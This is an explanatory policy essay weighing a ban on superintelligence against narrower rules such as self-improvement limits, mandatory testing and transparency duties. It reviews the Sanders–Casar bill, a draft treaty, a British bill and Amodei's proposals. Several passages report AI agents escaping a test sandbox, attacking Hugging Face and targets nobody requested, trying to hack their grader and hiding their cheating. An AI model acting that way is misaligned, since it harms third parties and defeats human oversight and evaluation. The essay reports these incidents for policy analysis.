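# Limited AI rules as a fallback to a prohibition on superintelligence

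## What a prohibition and a limited regime would each require

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that greatly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Many scientists and campaigners, and some legislators, want governments to prohibit anyone from developing it. Others would prefer, or settle for, narrower rules: limits on using AI systems to build their successors, compulsory testing before a model goes into use, and requirements that developers disclose what they know about the risks. These rules could also serve as a fallback if a prohibition never passes, binds too few countries, or fails to stop developers who evade it, though people mostly argue for the two approaches as rivals. How well the narrower rules could serve that purpose depends partly on what each approach would require of developers and governments.

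A superintelligence would draft a lease better than the best lawyer and design a drug trial better than the best pharmacologist. A chess program that beats every grandmaster can do neither, so it is not superintelligent. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Most AI laboratories already have AI tools writing code for new models, according to Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate*, a Romanian news report. In full recursive self-improvement, the AI would create its successors almost entirely on its own. There is a wide range between the two, in which people still choose the problems and AI systems do more and more of the work.

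A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The term does not cover a company that only uses those models, such as a bank that rents one to answer customers' questions. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model within the company, before or without public release. For example, an engineer might ask an unreleased model to find a bug in the code that will train the next one. A rule that applies only at public release would not cover this use.

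### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known call for a prohibition is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a single sentence launched on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg Law reported the launch that day in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

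The Statement's signatories are unusually varied. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck from the American right, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders, a papal adviser on AI, Prince Harry and Meghan, and five Nobel laureates. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, reported over 50,000 names in its newsletter on the launch. The Statement's own page later showed 71,390, including 5,000 from an identically worded petition by the campaign group Ekō.

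The institute released a poll of Americans alongside it. In the poll, 64% thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% supported robust regulation, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, claimed based on the last figure that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. That doesn't follow, since a person can dislike unregulated development and still want their own country to develop superintelligence first. The poll should also be read with some caution because it is an advocacy group's own, and it shows at least as much support for regulation as for a prohibition.

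The sentence leaves much open, including what it would prohibit. The Statement's preamble refers to systems that outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, Hardin says "most" cognitive tasks, and Bloomberg Law wrote of AI vastly more capable than humans without mentioning tasks. The difference could decide a case, since a system that beat everyone at mathematics, programming and law but was mediocre at running a meeting might meet the "most" definition but not the "essentially all" one. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the American legislators Sanders and Casar of their September 2026 bill, sets a still lower threshold of matching human performance across a broad range of tasks.

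All of these wordings describe what a finished system can do. To stop such a system from being developed, a regulator needs something to check before or during training. One candidate is perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI has suggested using it with other tests for a related purpose, setting capability thresholds. The Statement does not address whether such a score tracks the abilities people fear.

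The two conditions for lifting the prohibition are just as vague. Nobody has said which scientists must agree, how many of them, or who announces that they have. "Public buy-in" might mean a poll, a referendum or a vote in a legislature, in one country or worldwide. The scientific condition requires consensus that superintelligence *will* be developed safely, so proof that it *can* be would not be enough. Scientists would also have to judge how companies and governments will behave.

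Signatories of the Statement disagree about whether it asks for a ban. Russell said that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The actor Stephen Fry called superintelligence "a frontier too far" that there is no need to reach for. On Russell's reading, the Statement resembles a very strict licensing rule, which is closer to mandatory testing than the word "prohibition" suggests. Fry's reading would not allow anyone to build superintelligence, even under licence.

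According to the Center for AI Safety, the policy writer Dean Ball and others objected that the Statement doesn't explain how to implement a moratorium, which would be hard to do. The blogger Scott Alexander and others answered that a statement of consensus is useful because it motivates people to work out the details. That seems a fair defence of an open letter, but anyone who wants to compare a prohibition with limited rules has to look elsewhere for details of the prohibition.

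*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains the full text of a model treaty intended to hold off superintelligence until developers can build it safely. It acknowledges that the agreement would give up the American lead in AI, risk leaks of sensitive information through verification, and impose costs on industry and financial markets, but argues that a race would be worse. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, by ControlAI, a campaign group that wants a global prohibition, rejects a purely American ban on new data centres as unilateral disarmament. It proposes conditional agreements instead, so that no country puts itself at a disadvantage by acting alone.

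A prohibition needs a limit that inspectors can check before anyone crosses it, a body with the power to enforce it, and enough participating countries that those that stop don't simply fall behind those that continue. It would not require shutting down the AI that people already use. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, points out that companies could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow and everyone could keep using today's chatbots as before.

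### Three limited rules

A self-improvement limit restricts the use of a model to build more capable models. It applies after training, when a developer would otherwise put the new model to work on its successor, which is often before public release. The limit can be a ban, a cap or a delay. Casar says that his and Sanders's bill would halt AI that develops new AI "instead of humans", according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. A waiting period is milder. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested 60 to 90 days, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The wait applies automatically to every model the law covers, so nobody first has to prove that a particular model is dangerous. A regulator is involved only if it can extend the wait, as it could under Amodei's version. The rule's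 weakness is that the forbidden use is hard to define, because a model that helps with ordinary programming inside an AI company is usually close to helping with the next model.

Mandatory evaluation regulates the decision to put a model to use. Testers examine the model for dangerous capabilities and behaviour. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that the list Amodei put forward in June 2026 covered cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research. Most versions apply before public release, while stricter ones also apply before internal deployment or even before training begins. Who has the power to refuse matters more here than anywhere else, because a duty to test without that power only produces a report. The United States does not yet require testing. The executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 set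 up a voluntary process for sharing models with the government before release, as ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* notes. It also matters who carries the burden of proof. The authority may have to show that a model is too dangerous, or the developer may first have to show that its safeguards are good enough, in which case silence or doubt counts against release.

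Transparency duties require developers to disclose information or let others inspect their work. A developer might have to publish its risk assessments, report serious incidents, or admit outside inspectors, at any stage from planning a training run to years after release. The most intrusive version places an evaluator inside the company with access close to an employee's. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes such evaluators, who would check that the company follows the safety practices it claims to follow, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. A pure transparency duty gives nobody the power to block a project. If it works, it does so by informing those who can act through other powers, such as a regulator, a court, a legislature, or a large customer. That makes it the weakest of the limited rules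 taken alone, and possibly the easiest to pass. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs that whistleblower protections and mandatory incident reporting might command supermajorities in the United States Congress, though he is not sure.

### What "fallback" can mean

Calling one of these rules a fallback can cause confusion because the term has three possible meanings. The rule might be a *substitute*, which has to contain the danger on its own for as long as development continues because governments never adopt a prohibition. It might be a *stopgap*, in force only until a prohibition arrives. A stopgap can be imperfect and still work, provided that it buys time and does not make the prohibition harder to get. Or it might be a *second layer* that supplements a prohibition already in force and is meant to catch developers who violate it by mistake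 or in secret. Sanders and Casar's bill includes such a layer, since the agency that would enforce the ban would also monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities throughout their life cycle.

Suppose a law required developers to test each new model for six months before releasing it to the public. Alongside a prohibition, this could be a good second safeguard. If a company had built a prohibited model without realizing it, testers might find out before millions of people had access. Without a prohibition, the same law would be a poor substitute, because the company could keep training larger models during the six months and use the unreleased one to help. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an analysis from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, argues more generally that holding models back "isn't pacing", because capabilities grow just as fast as before.

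The six-month hold would be partly useful as a stopgap. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are about six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from the Americans. A hold on American releases would deprive them of roughly six months of new models to learn from. That might give diplomats a more stable balance between the two countries to negotiate over. It would not give them more time, because American laboratories would still be moving towards superintelligence as fast as before.

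### Why the choice became practical in 2026

Until 2026, most of this existed only in open letters and draft treaties. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and Anthropic and Meta acknowledged break-ins by their own models, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) reports that on 28 July over a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support work on the tools needed to pace automated AI development, and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. In September, Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, and ten House members from both parties pressed for action on less sweeping ones. The November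 elections then gave the Democrats at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, by Wiblin's count. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, and Trump opposes binding regulation of any kind. A prohibition has therefore been proposed in Congress but is unlikely to pass soon, which is the situation where a fallback matters most.

### Where the positions part

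Some people will accept only a prohibition. Casar responded to Amodei's proposals by saying that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026), and ControlAI argues that policies which do not target superintelligence directly will predictably fail. Others want limited rules instead of a prohibition. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and wants to slow it enough for safety work to keep up. A third group would take limited rules now as a step towards something stronger. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be good to start with domestic regulation and then try to expand it into international coordination.

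Much of the disagreement is about self-improvement. It is unclear whether a legislature can write a limit that separates AI assistance from AI-run research, and whether such a limit, if it held, would prevent superintelligence or only delay it. The parties also differ on how far a test can show that a model is safe, what an inspector inside a company would be able to see, and how well any of these rules would work if a prohibition bound only one country or a determined developer ignored it. There is also a political dispute over whether limited rules would build the agencies and inspection practices that a prohibition would need, or persuade legislators that they have already dealt with the problem.

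## The case for accepting nothing less than a prohibition

Campaigners and legislators who refuse to settle for limited rules mostly do so for one of four reasons: a mistake would be irreversible, nobody knows where the danger begins, a clear line is easier to agree on, or weak rules make things worse. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley research nonprofit, are among the best known. They wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. ControlAI makes a similar case to legislators, and Sanders and Casar make it in Congress. A person can accept one argument without the others, and the arguments don't all support the same policy.

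### No second try

- A superintelligence that people could not control might kill everyone, or take power from them for good.
- Nobody would then be in a position to correct the mistake.
- Most regulation improves by correcting mistakes. After a plane crashes, investigators find the fault and regulators order every airline to fix it.
- Therefore governments should stop anyone from building a superintelligence, instead of waiting to learn from the first one.

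Casar complained in a September 2026 release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders that the average food truck faces more regulation than cutting-edge AI. If the case for a prohibition is right, regulating AI as strictly as food trucks would not be enough either. An inspector can close a truck after a dozen customers fall ill and prevent further illness, but it might be impossible to stop a superintelligence after it first causes harm.

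Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*, a Turkish news report, describes a warning Russell gave in Westminster that month. He thinks that if development continues without government regulation, the best realistic outcome is a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, such as coordinated sabotage of power grids or financial systems, and the worse outcome is that humanity irreversibly loses control. His warning is about *unregulated* development, so it supports strict regulation as much as it supports a prohibition. It also allows for a disaster that people would survive and could learn from. The attack on Hugging Face was a small example, since people were able to investigate it afterwards. Supporters of a prohibition can answer that people recovered only because the models were not yet capable enough to stop them, and that there may not be another warning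 before humanity loses control.

The argument also depends on how likely the disaster is, and people who take the danger seriously disagree widely about that. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes two employees of AI companies who endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, calls an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path, while Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, says only that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. A 10% chance of extinction would justify giving up a great deal, but how much people would give up under a prohibition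 depends on what they could still do with the AI that remained legal and on how long the prohibition lasted.

Someone who prefers limited rules can accept all these premises and still reject the conclusion. Irreversibility is a good reason not to rely on learning from accidents, but a very strict licensing authority would also act before any harm occurs, by refusing permission until a developer has shown its model to be safe. The choice between a ban and such a licence depends on whether anyone can show in advance that a model is safe. Critics of safety cases (structured arguments that a given use of a model is acceptably safe) doubt that anyone can.

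### An unknown threshold

- At some level of capability, an AI system would be able to escape human control and destroy humanity.
- Nobody knows which level that is, or how much more training it would take to reach it.
- A limited rule lets developers continue until a model shows signs of danger.
- Therefore developers should stop well short of any level that might be the dangerous one.

Suppose a developer tests a model, finds that it can't design a pathogen, and then trains a new model with ten times the computing power. The developer can't tell from the earlier test what the new model will be able to do. If the new model is dangerous, the developer finds out only after creating it.

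*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, puts this reasoning into legal form. Its first article forbids superintelligence and any activity that materially advances towards it, because of "the uncertainty as to when further progress would produce ASI" (artificial superintelligence). If a developer exceeded the treaty's training limits without permission, inspectors would presume that it was trying to build a superintelligence, without having to prove that the model was dangerous.

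The same ignorance makes it hard to know where to set the prohibition's own limits. The drafters call their numbers guesses that need further study. Developers passed the treaty's main training limit years ago without creating a superintelligence, so the limit is probably low enough for now. It may not stay low enough, because researchers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computation. The draft therefore restricts that research too. In an emergency, it lets the head of a new international agency change the limits immediately for 30 days, after which the agency's council has to agree. The agency would also test the models that countries were still allowed to train, and use the results to decide whether to revise the limits. Even this prohibition depends partly on testing, though a misleading test would do less damage when the models are far from the frontier.

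A critic could add that the argument would have forbidden every large model of the past several years, since developers built each one without knowing what it would be able to do. That is true, though supporters of a prohibition can reply that surviving those models doesn't make the next one safe. But the critic's point does mean that the argument alone can't establish how large the safety margin should be, since stopping one model generation short and stopping five short would both satisfy it.

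### A clear line

- Companies and countries will stop only if they can tell that their rivals have stopped as well.
- It is easier to tell whether a rival has trained a very large model than whether it trained one carefully.
- Therefore rivals will find it easier to agree on a prohibition than on a graded set of duties.

The size of an AI project does seem easier to verify than the care taken over it. Inspectors can count chips and measure the electricity they use, but two honest experts might disagree about whether a company took adequate precautions.

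The arms treaties that *If Anyone Builds It* cites as precedents only partly support the argument, because many of them set limits above zero. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union 6,000 deployed warheads each, on no more than 1,600 missiles and bombers. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each side two missile-defence sites, and later one. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which instead banned most nuclear delivery systems within a range of distances, collapsed after the United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian non-compliance. Rivals can therefore agree on a numerical limit as well as a ban, provided that inspectors can count what is limited. A 90-day waiting period is also clear in length, although the activity it forbids is harder to define.

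The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties, is a more awkward precedent. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and acquired nuclear weapons, and North Korea did so after leaving. Most people still count the treaty as a success because without it there might be many more nuclear states. But the prohibition's drafters consider a single superintelligence, built by any country outside their treaty, as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange, so by their standard each exception of this kind would be a catastrophe.

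"Superintelligence" isn't a clear line. The sponsors of the American bill changed their definition within three weeks, and the British bill uses a third. The clear line in these proposals is a limit on computation, which stands in for superintelligence because inspectors can measure computation. Legislators could attach the same limit to a licence or a testing requirement. But under a ban, nobody has to judge whether an applicant deserves an exception, which is a real advantage if the applicants are rich companies and the officials lack expertise.

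### Weak rules as permission

- Companies in a race will do whatever the law permits.
- A law that permits development on certain conditions lets any company that meets them continue with official approval.
- Legislators who have passed such a law have less time for a stronger one, and less reason to think they need it.
- Therefore campaigners should refuse weak rules, even when they can't yet get a prohibition.

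Sanders argues against partial measures with the analogy of a car heading for a cliff: "you don't just ease up on the gas pedal. You hit the brakes", as Orlando Advocate quotes him. According to MeriTalk, his office notes that the large AI companies have said they would pause if their technology became difficult to operate safely, and claims that none has taken meaningful steps to do so. That claim is too sweeping, since Mynavi News reported that Anthropic has postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. But a company that postpones training voluntarily can resume it whenever it likes.

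Most of this evidence concerns voluntary promises. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes Casar telling reporters that relying on commitments companies make based on their own risk tolerance "is not how this works in any other industry". He's right, but other industries mostly have binding rules short of a prohibition. A pharmaceutical company needs approval to sell a drug, for example, and people don't regard that requirement as permission to harm patients. Showing that weak rules do harm would require cases where a *binding* limited rule made companies race faster or legislators lose interest.

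There is little direct evidence so far on whether weak AI rules displace strong ones. In July 2026, Republicans and Democrats sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their increasingly autonomous systems, according to Mynet. Two months later, legislators in the United States and Britain proposed outright bans, so the milder bill evidently didn't keep everyone from pursuing a ban. But it had not become law, and the worry is about what happens after a weak rule passes. That question has to be examined through historical comparison.

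The argument also works only if refusing a weak rule makes a strong one more likely. If a prohibition has no realistic chance of passing for several years, refusing a weak rule may leave companies with no rule in the meantime. Someone who expects superintelligence within two or three years would consider that worse than having the weak rule, unless the weak rule would have achieved nothing.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

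Sanders and Casar introduced their bill on 23 September 2026, when they issued a release with the words "today introduced" and Roll Call described a bill that still had no number. MeriTalk dates the introduction to 3 September, but the sponsors only announced the bill then. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the full text was not yet public, and Mynet reported the following week that Sanders's office expected to introduce the bill in the coming weeks. Landes' *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* lists the Senate version as S. 5493 and the House version as H.R. 10538, and reported after the November elections that both were still in committee. They will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so supporters will have to introduce them again.

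The bill combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban on developing or deploying a superintelligence. Under the summary that Sanders and Casar published on 3 September, a system only had to "match or exceed" human performance, or be easy to modify so that it did, to count as a superintelligence. By 23 September, the sponsors described a superintelligence as a system that "exceeds" human performance across most domains. A model only as good as a competent lawyer, accountant and programmer might have met the earlier definition but would not meet the later one. Neither description makes clear whether "human" refers to an average person or to the best expert in each field. Both also include any system capable of disempowering humanity, for example by overthrowing the American government, regardless of how it performs on other tasks.

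The pause is easier to apply. Landes reports that it covers systems trained with more than 10^25 operations (single pieces of arithmetic, such as one multiplication), a figure that the sponsors' summary and release do not mention. The pause would last until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had established safety rules and a process for reviewing models. A president could prolong the pause by setting up the department slowly, or shorten it by setting up the department quickly and appointing people who would write lenient rules. President Trump would presumably do the latter if the choice fell to him. He told the United Nations that "we will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

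After the pause, developers would have to submit plans to the department before developing an advanced system and get its final approval before releasing the system to the public. The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which according to Roll Call include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Read strictly, the deception clause might cover models that already exist, since Axios reports that OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating during the Hugging Face attack. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems. Since the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, a developer might be able to keep such a model by training the deception out of it, if a reliable method is known.

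A person who violated or tried to circumvent the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison. A company could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as a legal action that forces it to dissolve, cancel its charter and permanently stop doing business. This is a far greater threat to a frontier developer than a fine, but its severity might also make a court hesitate to impose it.

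The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department towards international agreements banning superintelligence. The American pause would not wait for those agreements, and Casar acknowledges that people in the technology industry and elsewhere object to this. It is somewhat odd that ControlAI advised on a bill that would pause the most advanced American development whether or not China did the same. The group objects to a purely American ban on data centres, and Mynet reports that its founder, Andrea Miotti, says only international agreements can prevent someone from developing superintelligence in another country.

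### The draft treaty

The treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website is a more complete attempt to close off the routes to superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as an AI with enough superhuman cognitive ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Its practical limits depend on how much computation a developer uses:

| Computation used in training | What the treaty would require |
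|---|---|
| Below 10^22 operations | No report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 operations | A report in advance, and approval by the international agency |
| Above 10^24 operations | A ban, with exceptions only by a two-thirds vote of the agency's council |

The treaty would set a lower ceiling of 10^23 operations for further training of an existing model, so that a company could not keep improving a model trained before the treaty. The general ceiling is a tenth of the level at which the American bill's pause would begin.

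In the middle band, a developer would have to hand over its training code and give the agency supervised access to its data. The agency could watch the training, ask for copies of the unfinished model, and order a halt if it saw worrying behaviour. If the agency did not respond to a report within 30 days, the developer could go ahead. This is surprisingly lenient for a treaty meant to prevent extinction, since under a strict licensing law, silence would count as a refusal. But the agency could extend its deadline as often as it liked.

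To enforce the limits, inspectors would have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, every country would have to move any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a facility that the agency monitors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. At the speed given in the treaty, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. They would have to run nonstop at full speed for two years to reach the 10^24 ceiling, so it would be difficult to cross it with one small, undeclared cluster. But the same cluster would pass 10^22 operations in about a week. Someone could therefore do a training run in the middle band without telling the agency, and monitoring large clusters would not reveal it.

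Inspectors at the declared sites could use cameras, power measurements and reruns of reported work to check for forbidden training, while still allowing people to use existing models. If the agency could not verify what a set of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Any country could also request an inspection of a suspected site in another country. If a majority of the agency's 15-member council approved, the host country would have 24 hours to grant access. These provisions alone would not determine how well governments could verify one another's compliance.

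The treaty would also restrict research, since better methods could make small training runs dangerous. The agency would classify work on more capable models, more efficient training or better AI chips as controlled or banned. It could interview researchers, track where former ones work, and place auditors inside high-risk organizations. This may be more practical than it sounds, because there may be few leading researchers to monitor. The drafters cite David Luan, then head of Amazon's laboratory for artificial general intelligence, who estimated that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model. The research restrictions would also be the hardest part of the treaty to reconcile with free speech. In 1979 the American government tried to stop a magazine from publishing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb but then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court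 never ruled on whether the government could treat such ideas as secret from the moment they are conceived.

Under the treaty, if sanctions and other measures failed, a country with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could sabotage, seize or bomb their facilities. This would apply to countries that never joined the treaty and to those that left. A country could withdraw on 12 months' notice, but would first have to give up its large clusters or make them permanently unusable. Any attack would have to be a last resort, proportionate, and limited to stopping the development, but it could still mean attacking a nuclear-armed state over a data centre. Taking that risk makes sense only to someone who thinks a superintelligence would probably be at least as bad as the war that might follow, and people disagree about that probability.

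### The British bill

ControlAI drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. It would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying or operating a superintelligence. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, the bill defines a superintelligence as a system that can cause serious damage to British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities responsible. A highly intelligent system that posed no such threat would therefore be legal. A regulator would have difficulty applying this definition to an unfinished model, so the bill would also give the government powers to monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources or inputs that developers could use to build a superintelligence.

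The bill is unlikely to become law. Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, meaning it comes from an individual MP rather than the government, and few such bills pass. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, and that the government replied that a ban was not the right approach. The Commons scheduled the bill's second reading, the first debate on its general principles, for 13 November. Its sponsors have at least put the idea of a ban before a G7 parliament, which Sobel says nobody had done before.

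### How many people would accept nothing less

All three proposals contain limited rules, such as licensing in the American bill and the draft treaty, and restrictions on precursors in the British proposal. Two of them would also limit AI that builds AI. According to Common Dreams, Casar says his bill targets recursive self-improvement. The treaty's research restrictions are broader than most self-improvement limits because they apply to better ways of building AI whether a person or an AI system discovers them. In all three proposals the limited rules supplement a prohibition, and someone can support them in that role while thinking they would fail as a substitute.

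Several supporters of a ban also back limited rules that would apply without one. LBC's *UK 'ill-euipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI, committee warns* reports that Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which Sobel chairs, has called for a single AI regulator, mandatory transparency, and stricter duties for riskier systems. Sobel said regulation should be "proportionate" and aim at the greatest risks. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* lists ControlAI as a backer of British efforts that include an amendment giving the government a last-resort power to halt a runaway system. If that is accurate, ControlAI supports an indirect policy even though it claims such policies will predictably fail. Sanders and Casar describe their own bill as a starting point.

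The clearest rejection of intermediate measures comes from If Anyone Builds It. A footnote to the treaty discusses governments that might prefer "smaller steps first", such as measures that let research continue but make it possible to shut it down later. The drafters advise against this because "the situation is already clearly out-of-hand" and they doubt that it will become much clearer before it is too late. This objection to using limited rules as a stopgap depends on how little time is left. If governments had ten years, it might be well worth spending a few of them building the means to stop. The drafters evidently don't regard the question as closed, because the same footnote adds that MIRI's technical governance team is working on proposals for governments that choose the smaller steps anyway.

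## The case for limited rules instead of a prohibition

Dario Amodei agrees with the treaty's drafters that there is little time left, but he concludes that governments should slow AI development instead of stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the first of two essays, Amodei (2026) writes that he was alarmed that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He was also alarmed that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had gone after targets nobody asked them to attack and had tried to hack the program that graded them. He worries that within six to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same faults could hijack computers across the entire internet.

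### Why slow down instead of stopping

In the second essay, Amodei gives three reasons for rejecting a pause: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely.

The argument about authoritarian states applies only to a pause that those states don't join. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that bound everyone. If he would, limited rules are his second choice, for a world without a treaty. If he wouldn't, as the word "undesirable" suggests, his case has to rest on the benefits of AI and the possibility of building it safely.

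Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. A prohibition that delayed medicine by a few years would also lead to deaths, though nobody could identify the victims. The number would depend on what the prohibition covered. A ban on superintelligence alone would let researchers keep building AI systems for drug discovery, while the draft treaty's ceiling would stop them from training almost any large new model for that purpose.

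The most important argument for limited rules is about safety. Amodei thinks the risk of disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong, so he rejects the comparison of building AI to rolling dice. If he's right, rules about how companies build AI reduce the danger directly. A prohibition reduces it only if everyone obeys, because it doesn't make a developer who ignores it more careful.

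He adds that well-built AI systems are likely to be among the best defences against badly built ones. This is probably the best argument that limited rules are better than a ban, and not just easier to pass. If someone evaded a ban, the countries that had obeyed it would have to defend themselves with older models. But the argument assumes that the defenders' own models are under control, and Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that it couldn't build AI safely, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would know.

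Amodei now wants to slow down, but in 2023 he thought a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compares studying the dangers with those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so he thinks an extra year or two of research before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

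A supporter of a prohibition could reply that this is a reason to take the year or two now, before anyone builds a stronger model. Amodei could answer that today's models may be as different from future ones as bacteria are from humans, so safety research has to advance alongside capabilities. That is plausible, but advancing them together risks finding a danger only after creating it, and the draft treaty is meant to avoid that risk.

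Amodei's case for binding rules is easier to accept. Anthropic's founding idea was a "race to the top", in which rivals copy a company's good practices to compete for staff and customers. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice drew them to Anthropic. But he now thinks a single company could endanger the public by breaking its voluntary commitments, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report. He had already written in a June essay that transparency laws and similar measures were not enough.

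### Five principles for a law

The second essay proposes five principles for a law that would apply only to frontier developers. Suppose one of them starts training a model in January, finishes at the end of March, and wants to sell it in June.

**Risk assessment** would begin before training. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a Spanish-language summary, says the company would have to assess the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), its monitoring and its security. It would do this in January and again before its own engineers began using the model in April. It would also have to disclose serious incidents. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), the company could show sensitive material to independent evaluators or regulators without publishing it.

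Mowshowitz supports the requirement but doubts that anyone can write it in a way that stops a reluctant company from gaming it. He says Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53, a California law, and treats a separate one as its real framework.

Government agencies, or outside organizations they license, would test and audit the model. Testers would look for national security dangers, such as those involving biology, cybersecurity and loss of control, and would check whether thieves could steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If they found an unacceptable risk, the government could block the sale in June. It could also block training or internal use earlier in the year, through a defined administrative process.

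**Embedded evaluators** would work inside the company throughout, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks.

**The speed limit on self-improvement** is the waiting period of 60 to 90 days. If the new model was much more capable than earlier ones, the wait would run from the end of March until about the end of May or the end of June, with an exception for safety work. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running out of control.

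Amodei prefers **pacing the frontier** to a cap on computing power. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds, and the government would block any model that passed one without a matching improvement in safety. It could do this at either the training or the deployment stage. Amodei does not propose values for the thresholds.

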